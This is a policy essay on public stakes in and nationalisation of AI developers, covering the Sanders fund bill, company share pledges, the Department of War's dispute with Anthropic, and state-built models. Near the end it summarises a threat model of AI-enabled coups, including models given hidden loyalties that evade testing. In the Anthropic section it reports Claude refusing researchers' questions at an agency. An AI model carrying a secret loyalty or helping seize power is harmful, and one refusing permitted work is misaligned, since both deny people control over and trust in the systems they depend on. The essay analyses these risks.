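The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would use the tax system, so it would not need the companies' consent. Large AI companies would owe a tax, payable only in newly issued shares, until the Treasury held 50% of every class of their stock. They would have to issue the shares even if their charters forbade it. If a company paid too little, it would owe more shares, and the target for the Treasury's stake would rise to 60%.

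Under the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would also apply to every later issue of shares, including shares that employees receive as pay, although Sanders's office and most news reports call it a one-time tax. For each share a company sold to an investor, it would have to give the Treasury another. This would keep the public stake at half but make raising money much more expensive.

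Suppose the Treasury owns half of a developer worth $90 billion, and an investor puts in $10 billion. The company is now worth $100 billion. The Treasury still owns half, so its stake has risen from $45 billion to $50 billion. The investor has $10 billion of shares, which leaves $40 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $45 billion. Their $5 billion loss is half of the amount raised. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026 would have shifted $61 billion to the Treasury. Developers would probably borrow more instead of selling shares, because the bill does not tax loans, and companies with large debts are more likely to fail.

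The bill applies to companies whose AI businesses bring in more than $200 million a year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says the test covers money from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI business. The title also misstates Sanders's estimate, which is $1,000 a year. Reason is right that the bill reaches far beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

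The fund would need that breadth to reach the $7 trillion that Sanders expects it to hold. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion when he introduced the bill, so a 50% stake in each would have supplied $0.9 trillion, or 13% of the total. The rest would have to come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft.

Google would have to put its AI business into a separate company within 90 days, because the bill bars the companies it taxes from doing anything other than AI. This would make it possible to buy a share in Google's models alone, but large companies often take more than a year to plan such a split. The bill also bars firms with any other kind of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would force Amazon to give up its shares in Anthropic.

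A commission of seven people would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. Under the bill, the candidates would come from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the speaker of the House for the other three. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders emphasises that these lists would be bipartisan, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all of them. They would, however, have to consult senior members of both parties about five of the seats.

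The commission's power would vary between companies. At Nvidia, where thousands of investors hold the other half and many never vote, it would win almost any vote. At Anthropic, it would receive half of each class of shares, including a second copy of the special share through which the founders cast 50.1% of the votes. If the two copies split those votes, the commission would have exactly half of the total, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one by itself. It would also hold half of the class that elects most of the directors. The government and the founders would probably deadlock unless other shareholders sided with the government.

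### Gifts from the companies

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a much gentler version, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest for the long term in AI developers and other businesses that use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the paper, calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

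The paper's proposal became more concrete in talks with the Trump administration. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that each leading American developer donate 5% of its equity, while industry sources told Fortune (2026) that they expected a stake of 1% to 5%. According to Fortune, a donation would cost taxpayers nothing, but the government would probably have to either get permission from Congress to hold the shares or place them in an affiliated body.

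President Trump seemed to like the idea, telling reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). According to Semafor reporting relayed in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials considered holding the shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

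The accounts and a sovereign wealth fund would benefit different people. The accounts belong to named children, so a later government would find it hard to take the money back, but adults would get nothing. A sovereign wealth fund could pay everyone. Trump ordered officials to plan one in February 2025, but the administration had made little progress by the following summer, Fortune (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details of its talks with AI companies as of July.

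On 18 October, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic committed to putting 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The announcement did not give the baseline.

How the company counts those rises could matter a lot. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic reaches $3 trillion. If every rise of $500 billion counts, there have been four, and the fund could hold 13%. If each rise must be 50% above the previous one, there have been only two, at $1.5 trillion and $2.25 trillion, and the fund could hold 9%. The difference is worth $120 billion. Under either method, the board may decide to add nothing.

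Anthropic's fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. Putting 5% of Anthropic's shares in it would not yet give anything away, because Anthropic's shareholders would also own the fund. The public would benefit only when the fund sold shares and spent the money, or gave shares to an outside party. Until then, no citizen or government would have a right to any of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

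The money could still do a lot of good, since 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at the offer price. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, the company mentioned large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations", and named AI's effect on jobs as one concern. It also ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

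Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges will together commit about 20% of its shares to public purposes. The founders own a little over 9% of the company if the total includes shares it would issue for options and notes, as the $75 billion figure does. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, or about 7.5% of the company. The fund adds 5%, and pledges by employees, which the company matches, must account for most of the rest. All of this is philanthropy, so the donors or the company choose who benefits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead.

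The table sets these plans beside the Intel stake.

| Plan | Size | Who gives up value | Who votes the shares | What citizens receive | Legal route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each AI company above the threshold | All its shareholders, without payment | A commission of seven | Up to 5% of the fund each year, if Congress approves | Act of Congress, which companies might challenge in court | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January |
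| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | None stated in the paper; later 5% of each leading developer | Shareholders of companies that join | Not settled | Possibly direct payments | Gift, probably with approval from Congress | Proposal |
| Trump administration's talks | Not published | Shareholders of companies that agree | Not published | Possibly shares in children's accounts | Voluntary deals | No published terms |
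| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5%, possibly more later | Anthropic's shareholders | Probably nobody while Anthropic owns the fund | Grants or payments that Anthropic chooses | Stockholder approval | Announced in October |
| Intel stake | About 10% | Intel's shareholders, in return for $8.9 billion | The government, mostly with the board | Nothing directly | Existing law | In place since August 2025 |

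### What would people be paid?

Sanders's figure of $1,000 is easy to reproduce. A $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% a year distributes $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million Americans.

| Fund | Value | 5% of it each year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| The same fund after share prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
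| 5% of the same companies, not 50% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic only, at their latest valuations | $138 billion | $6.9 billion | $20 |

The bill bases each payment on the fund's average value over the fiscal year. If prices fell by half midway through the year, the average would be $5.25 trillion and the payment $768. The next year's payment would be $512. Averaging over a longer period would make the fall more gradual. Alaska's yearly payment, which depends on politics as well as markets, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

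The bill would not legally entitle anyone to the $1,000. It only authorises Congress to spend the money each year, on direct payments or on health care, education, housing and the environment, so Congress could choose to send out no payments at all.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Fortune (2026) described the cash as a 5% dividend from the AI companies, but the bill does not require any company to pay one. A company that pays a dividend must also pay it on the privately owned half of its shares, so the fund would receive $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. OpenAI lost money in 2025, and most developers want to spend whatever they earn on computing.

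The commission could sell shares instead. Under the bill, payments must not require a sale, but the commission is not clearly forbidden to choose one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its record offering and the accompanying private sale. The commission would have to sell $350 billion of shares, about three times as much, every year. If the fund sold a twentieth of its holding each year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% within ten years, and the public would lose votes along with the shares. To pay cash soon, a fund needs companies that already make large profits, such as chipmakers, more than it needs frontier developers.

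If the AI bubble burst, families who had come to count on the public dividend would lose about half of it in the example above. Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing in that case, which is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The dividend would probably fall at a bad time, because a collapse in AI shares would reduce people's retirement savings in the same months. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500.

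Critics on the right ask why a government in debt should own shares. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest a surplus, often from oil, while the United States owes $39 trillion, as The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) points out. This is a strong objection to borrowing money to buy shares, but a weaker one if the government gets them for free. Even then, the government could sell the shares to pay off debt. If it keeps them, it is in effect investing borrowed money in one volatile industry and hoping to earn more than the interest on its debt.

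### The shareholder that writes the rules

A government that owns shares in the developers it regulates has a conflict of interest. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

The government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a small stake would add little to the conflict, while a large one would add a lot. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the developers' pre-tax profits by $100 billion. The government would lose $21 billion in tax even if it owned no shares. If the companies pay out all their after-tax profits, a 5% stake would add about $4 billion to that loss. Someone who objects to a 5% stake because of this conflict should therefore also worry about the corporate income tax. A 50% stake would add $39.5 billion, bringing the total to $60.5 billion, nearly three times the loss from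 tax alone.

Supporters of the Sanders bill can reply that its commission would not be an ordinary investor. It must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as solvency, and its directors could lawfully put those aims ahead of the company's profits. That answers part of the objection, but each time the directors chose safety over profit, the fund would have less to pay out. Voters who valued their $1,000 payments might then press the president and the Senate to choose different commissioners.

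A public stake would also make rescues look cheaper. A developer might need $50 billion to avoid collapse, and its shares might be worth $80 billion if it got the money. A government that gave it the money and owned no shares would lose the full $50 billion. If the government owned half the shares, they would be worth $40 billion after the rescue, so the rescue would seem to cost only $10 billion. Taxpayers are better off with the shares if the government would have rescued the company anyway, but if it would otherwise have let the company fail, owning shares may lead it into a bad rescue.

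The bill bans using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. This protects the fund, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. It would face more pressure to do so if every household received a payment that depended on AI shares.

### Shares in exchange for favours

Companies might also use a public stake to gain influence. The American Action Forum expects them to use government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to get an advantage in bidding for contracts. It thinks suppliers, too, might begin to compete more on their relationship with the White House and less on the quality of their products.

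The danger is greatest where each company negotiates its own gift of shares. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its own. Even if officials never mentioned the shares, a developer offering those same officials billions of dollars in shares might hope for better treatment, and one that refused might fear worse.

Setting one percentage by law for every large developer would remove most of that bargaining. In this respect, the Sanders bill and OpenAI's suggestion that all leading developers give 5% are safer than a series of voluntary deals. A rule barring later officials from asking for more shares or giving any back would also help.

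The bill creates a different problem by giving the same owner seats on every company's board. The think tank argues that directors with identical instructions would vote alike at competing companies, even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate them. The think tank goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds own parts of nearly every large company. But American antitrust law does restrict one person from serving on the boards of two competitors. Appointing different people at each company might technically comply with that rule, but they would all answer to the same seven commissioners.

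### Would the companies leave?

Critics who spoke to The Center Square predicted that a 50% levy would drive AI companies abroad. But the bill would generally still treat a developer that moved its legal home overseas as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company. It would do the same if managers still ran the company mainly from the United States and it had, for example, a quarter of its staff or income there. The main exception is for companies that already do substantial business in the new country.

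These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to escape the levy by registering in Dublin. They would be much less effective against engineers who resigned and started a new company in London or Singapore. Founders would be choosing between keeping all of their company and keeping half, so a 50% levy is large enough to affect where they start it. A 5% levy probably isn't, because companies can find investors and skilled staff much more easily in California.

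The sudden threshold may distort decisions inside the United States even more. Suppose a young company is worth $10 billion and its AI sales are just under $200 million. If one more customer would push it over the threshold, it has good reason to turn that customer away, because its shareholders would lose $5 billion. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because the bill counts businesses under common control together. A rate that rose gradually with size, like the Windfall Clause's, would avoid most of this problem.

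### Separating the money from the power

A government could accept non-voting shares, as Amazon and Google already do for much of Anthropic. Politicians then couldn't use the company's board to save jobs in their districts or appoint their friends, and investors would worry less. The government would still have an interest in higher profits, because non-voting shares pay the same as voting ones. The contract would also need to protect the fund from insiders who issued themselves more stock or never paid a dividend, and guarantee it the same price as other owners if somebody bought the company.

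The state can still veto a few dangerous decisions if it holds a golden share separately. The United States obtained one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. For an AI developer, a safety agency could hold a veto over, say, the release of a model that failed its tests, while a fund elsewhere in government held the non-voting shares. The officials with the veto would then not be responsible for the fund's returns.

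A second remedy is to have separate trustees vote the shares. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, the deal included shares carrying nearly 80% of the votes. The Reserve Bank was also AIG's lender, so it put the shares in a trust with three independent trustees, who voted them on behalf of the Treasury. Trustees for AI shares could be given long terms, barred from holding political office and required to publish each vote.

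Trustees can keep a president's instructions out of a company, but only if the president can't replace them. The Sanders bill lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court has weakened such protections for other officials since 2020, so a legislature would take a risk by relying on them. Trustees also don't change who receives the profits. The AIG trustees had to act in the Treasury's financial interest, and the Treasury still gained when AIG's shares rose.

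Independent investment managers could address the profit motive more directly by diversifying. If the fund received 5% of OpenAI and sold most of it over several years to buy shares across the world, a strict American safety law would hardly affect its value. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, so Norwegian ministers rarely regulate the companies it owns. OpenAI's paper also recommends a diversified fund. Diversifying would give the public a smaller claim on AI developers, which matters if the developers receive most of the gains from AI. But a fund that held the whole American market would still have much of its money in companies that profit from AI.

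The Sanders bill instead gives one commission the investments, the votes and a list of policy aims. Sanders told AP he wants the public to have "a significant seat at the table", which it would not get from non-voting shares or a diversified fund. Someone who wants only income to replace lost wages has no reason to insist on votes and would lose little by accepting both.

### Income without a say

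Most of these plans would give citizens money at best. Under OpenAI's plan, a person might receive payments but could not vote on anything. The Sanders bill would give the public's shares votes, but a commission would cast them, and citizens would influence it only by electing the president and Congress who choose its members. Someone who disliked how the commission voted on a model release would have to wait for the commissioners' five-year terms to end and hope that other voters still cared about the issue.

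Musk's suggestion would let people vote their own shares. If Anthropic divided 5% of its shares equally among Americans, each would get two or three, worth about $220 in total at the offer price. Even if every recipient voted the same way, they would have only a few per cent of the votes, because all Class A shares combined carry 49.9%. Many would also sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, a large number sold theirs cheaply, and insiders and wealthy buyers gained control of many of the companies.

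A fund could instead keep the shares together and let citizens elect its trustees. The trustees would have to answer to the public for their votes on the companies' decisions, and nobody could buy up the shares of people who needed money. But turnout might be low, and developers could spend heavily to get friendly candidates elected. Even excellent trustees with only 5% of a company could do little more than ask difficult questions at shareholder meetings, unless they also had the right to see safety reports or veto specified decisions.

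## What if the government ran the developers, or built its own models?

Non-voting shares would give the public money but no say in what a model does. People who worry more about power and danger than about money look instead to four main arrangements that let a government control the models.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can order how the model is used |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | The developer | The developer, though the government can veto listed decisions |
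| Soft nationalisation | The developer, perhaps with copies in secure government facilities | The developer, within limits and priorities that officials set |
| Full nationalisation | A government agency or its contractor | The government |
| Public option | A public body for its own model, private developers for theirs | The public body, for its own model only |

### A veto

A golden share lets officials block a company's decisions but not order it to act. The American government's golden share in US Steel lets it veto plant closures as well as moves abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration has already used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Judging by US Steel, politicians would want a golden share in an AI developer to cover job cuts in their districts as well as unsafe releases and foreign takeovers.

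Even a short list of vetoes gives officials bargaining power. If a developer needed their consent to a merger, they could withhold it until the developer lifted its restrictions on military use. A golden share can therefore give officials influence over decisions that aren't on the list, especially if those officials also buy the company's products.

### Control without ownership

In 2024, people who study AI policy began to argue that the United States would nationalise frontier AI softly, in steps, and not through a single takeover. The argument runs roughly as follows:

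1. Private American companies lead in frontier AI.
2. Their models will matter more and more to national security.
3. The government is determined to keep its military and technological lead.
4. So it will tighten its control as new dangers and rivals appear, and take ownership only if milder measures fail.

Each kind of control has mild and strict forms. Officials could first require developers to report how much computing power they use, then cap it, and finally take over the data centres. They could require security clearances for researchers, later stop them from working for foreign rivals, and in an extreme case put them on the government's payroll.

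The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts three stages of government control. Officials first see what developers are doing, then attach conditions to training and releases, and finally run secret versions of the models in secure facilities, with priority access to computing power in a crisis. The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 belongs to the second. A Chinese breakthrough, or a dangerous training run that officials learned about too late, could trigger the third.

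China's government has far more power over its developers than Washington has over American ones, yet it has mostly left them in private hands. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says a takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the work that made the companies useful. This is some evidence that full ownership is unattractive even to a state that could easily impose it.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that subsidies, equity stakes, export controls and government contracts already amount to nationalisation. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because it would also cover farming and aircraft manufacturing. A better test is whether a developer can refuse what the government wants and stay in business.

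### The Department of War and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

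In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth reportedly warned that he could use the Defense Production Act to get the technology on his own terms. Anthropic refused two days after the meeting.

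The government went well beyond finding another supplier. It ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military still used Anthropic's models in its war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

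Hegseth had relied on two laws, and courts reached opposite conclusions about his use of them. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had misused this law and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. The second covers the same kind of risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under that law by two votes to one.

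The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved such problems. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge in the majority called AI a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That worry applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

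The majority also held that the government did not have to show bad intentions, while the dissenting judge thought it did. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in their way. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

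There is a reasonable case for the government's original demand. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders, and soldiers can't renegotiate a contract during a battle. But "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has passed few laws, and no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The ban on unrelated business is also much harder to defend than buying from someone else.

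Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But it kept its weights, its restrictions and most of its customers, and in November it sold a record amount of stock. If the test is whether a company can refuse the government, the United States had not nationalised Anthropic, even softly. A state-owned developer could hardly have refused, and it could not have sued for retaliation, because a federal agency has no free-speech rights against the government it belongs to.

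### The case for taking the companies

Some developers' leaders have wondered about full nationalisation. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that this didn't seem very likely.

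The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that frontier models are expensive to train and out of date within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors concluded that the companies would never make lasting profits, Congress could split each one, turning its research side into a national laboratory and its data centres into a regulated utility, like a public water company, perhaps under local or regional ownership.

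The United States already has laboratories like this. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and employ the scientists, which lets them pay more than the civil service does. Schneier and Sanders would still bring pay at nationalized AI companies into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. But they also regard those employees as a large part of the companies' value, so the government could lose much of what it had taken over.

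A deeper problem with Schneier and Sanders's plan is that if free models are nearly as good, the public loses little when a developer collapses, and the government could simply run the free ones. Investors so far also don't seem to expect a collapse, at least at Anthropic, which they valued at about $1.5 trillion three months after the essay appeared. OpenAI's failure is easier to imagine, given its recent trouble raising money. In *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the industry's power, instead wants the government to rule out a rescue now. Schneier and Sanders would not bail out investors, but lenders and suppliers might still take bigger risks if they expected the government to take over a failed developer's contracts.

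The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the successful companies too. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to raise their share price. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

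If a model really were comparable to a nuclear weapon, few people would want a private company to own it, and Congress took ownership of nuclear material in 1946. But Ackerman also fears that AI is becoming part of the security state. Nationalisation would complete that process, and in 2026 it would have given control of Claude to the officials who wanted its restrictions removed.

Thierer opposes every version of state ownership. He thinks officials would choose which technical approaches to support, and companies would compete for their favour instead of for customers. He cites Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter appointed to run the agency that regulated American airlines. Kahn found the agency so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. Thierer's argument about competition is weaker at the frontier than in the rest of the industry, because so few companies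 can afford to train these models. He also treats a small public stake as nearly the same as a takeover, although a non-voting shareholder can't choose a company's technical approach.

### What American law allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and it had rejected a similar power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents are strongest when Congress has approved their actions and weakest when they act against its will. A president who seized OpenAI by order today would probably be in the same weak legal position as Truman.

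Congress could pass a law to take the companies, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay "just compensation", normally the market price at the time. Courts generally disregard price changes caused by the planned seizure, so the government shouldn't be able to lower a company's price by threatening to take it. Temporary control can also be expensive. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had run for a few months during the Second World War. Bernie Sanders's bill tries to avoid compensation by calling its transfer of shares a tax, and the courts would have to decide whether it is one.

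The Defense Production Act is much weaker than Ackerman suggests. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act now mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce materials, collect information and pay for new production. The president could use it to make a developer serve the Pentagon first, but not to take the developer's shares or weights.

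It is less clear whether the Act could override a developer's terms of use. Under the current rules, a supplier may refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. A developer would presumably argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is a regular term, and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it doesn't sell. The government could reply that the ban restricts use and is not a term of sale, and it could also rewrite the rules.

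A failing company would cost less to take over. After the AIG rescue of 2008, a large shareholder sued over the stake the government had taken. A judge found in 2015 that the government had exceeded its powers, but he awarded nothing because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later dismissed the claim on other grounds. This supports Schneier and Sanders's case, but the government may still have to pay for a bankrupt company's assets. Congress moved the lines of the bankrupt Penn Central railway into a new company, Conrail, in 1976, and the government eventually had to pay about $2.1 billion for them.

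American law therefore makes it expensive for the government to take ownership of a developer without its consent, but fairly cheap to control one. This is a strong reason to expect soft nationalisation before full nationalisation.

### What a purchase would cost

The most recent valuations give a rough idea of the compensation.

| Company | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fundraising, December 2026 | $1.25 trillion |
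| Anthropic | Offer price, November 2026, counting options and notes | $1.5 trillion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listing, June 2026 | $1.77 trillion |
| Total | | $4.52 trillion |

In June, before Anthropic's listing, Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026) put the combined value of the three companies at nearly $4 trillion. Much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites, which the government wouldn't need to buy. The table leaves out Google, whose models have no separate price.

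Buying OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost $2.75 trillion, or about $8,000 for each American. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $110 billion a year in interest. In return, it would own two valuable companies. But if so many staff left that the companies lost a quarter of their value, taxpayers would be almost $700 billion poorer. The government would also take on Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure.

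The compensation would depend heavily on the date of the purchase. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at about $87.63 early the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker. That difference would have changed the compensation by about $170 billion. On the same day, a senior Pentagon official told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Remarks like his can move a share price, so courts would have to work out which falls the government had caused.

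### A public model beside the private ones

A government that builds its own model doesn't have to compensate anyone. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares such a model to the postal service. The model would be available to everyone, and private companies would have to match its price and standards to keep their customers. Public officials would also have to decide openly which copyrighted works to train on and who gets access when there isn't enough computing power for everyone.

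In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built a model called Apertus and released it in September 2025, with its weights, training methods and data sources open to inspection. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this version needed about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

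On its developers' own tests of general knowledge, Apertus did about as well as Llama 3.1, an open model Meta had released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and frontier models have improved a lot since. Apertus is useful to researchers and to public bodies that want a model they can inspect, but it puts little pressure on OpenAI to lower its prices.

A public model at the frontier would be a much larger project. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, judging by its revenue and operating loss. Schneier and Sanders put all federal research and development spending at $200 billion. User fees could cover much of the cost, as they do for Anthropic, but Congress would have to accept the risk that users would prefer the private models.

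*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing weights isn't enough, because most people can't run a large model. As of May 2025, a small version of Meta's Llama had about 6 million downloads a month, while a comparable model from a nonprofit laboratory had only 29,000. The paper therefore proposes that governments also pay for hosting and further training. Governments could also serve groups that companies neglect, as Sweden did when it trained a model because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish.

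Supporters of public development accept that government technology projects are often slow and badly run, but reply that governments also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. None of those had to compete with companies that release a better product every few months. A cheaper first step would be for the government to own the computers and let others train models on them. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) suggests using the Act to build this capacity rather than seize it.

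A public option does little about dangerous private models, since their owners can carry on as before. It suits people who mainly fear dependence on a few companies.

### Would state ownership concentrate power further?

A government that owned the developers would control frontier AI as well as the army, the police and the tax office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this combination is dangerous. People who seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove this protection.

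Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that testing fails to find. Or a small group could keep exclusive control of a model good enough at hacking, strategy or weapons design to overpower everyone else. Nationalisation would make the first and third easier for a president. Private ownership leaves all three open to a company's executives, though they wouldn't command an army at the start.

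A related debate is whether the United States should have one national project or several private ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would lead a single project, partly because he doubted that companies could protect their weights from Chinese spies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, tentatively argues against a single project. Such a project might have better security and would end the race among American companies, but it might also prompt China to race harder, and it would have no domestic rival to keep it in check.

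More projects also mean more people who might attempt a coup. As an invented example, suppose each project has a 2% chance of ending up with a leader who tries, and half of attempts succeed when there is only one project. The chance of a successful coup is then 1%. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is nearly 10%, so five are safer than one only if the other projects and the state can stop about nine in ten attempts. Having several developers therefore helps only if they stay close enough in ability to resist each other.

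Thierer's strongest argument is about speech. He notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A government that owned a popular chatbot could change its answers without threatening anyone. The First Amendment might not help, because it restricts how the government treats other people's speech much more than what the government says for itself. A public option would have the same problem, but its users could switch to a private model.

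Some safeguards would reduce the danger under any owner. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them, and outside auditors could check the models for hidden loyalties. Courts and legislators could have access to models as capable as the president's. The military could buy from several developers, so no one developer could corrupt all its systems. These measures are easier to enforce when the government and the developer are separate organisations, because each has a reason to report the other's misconduct.

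### If the government changes

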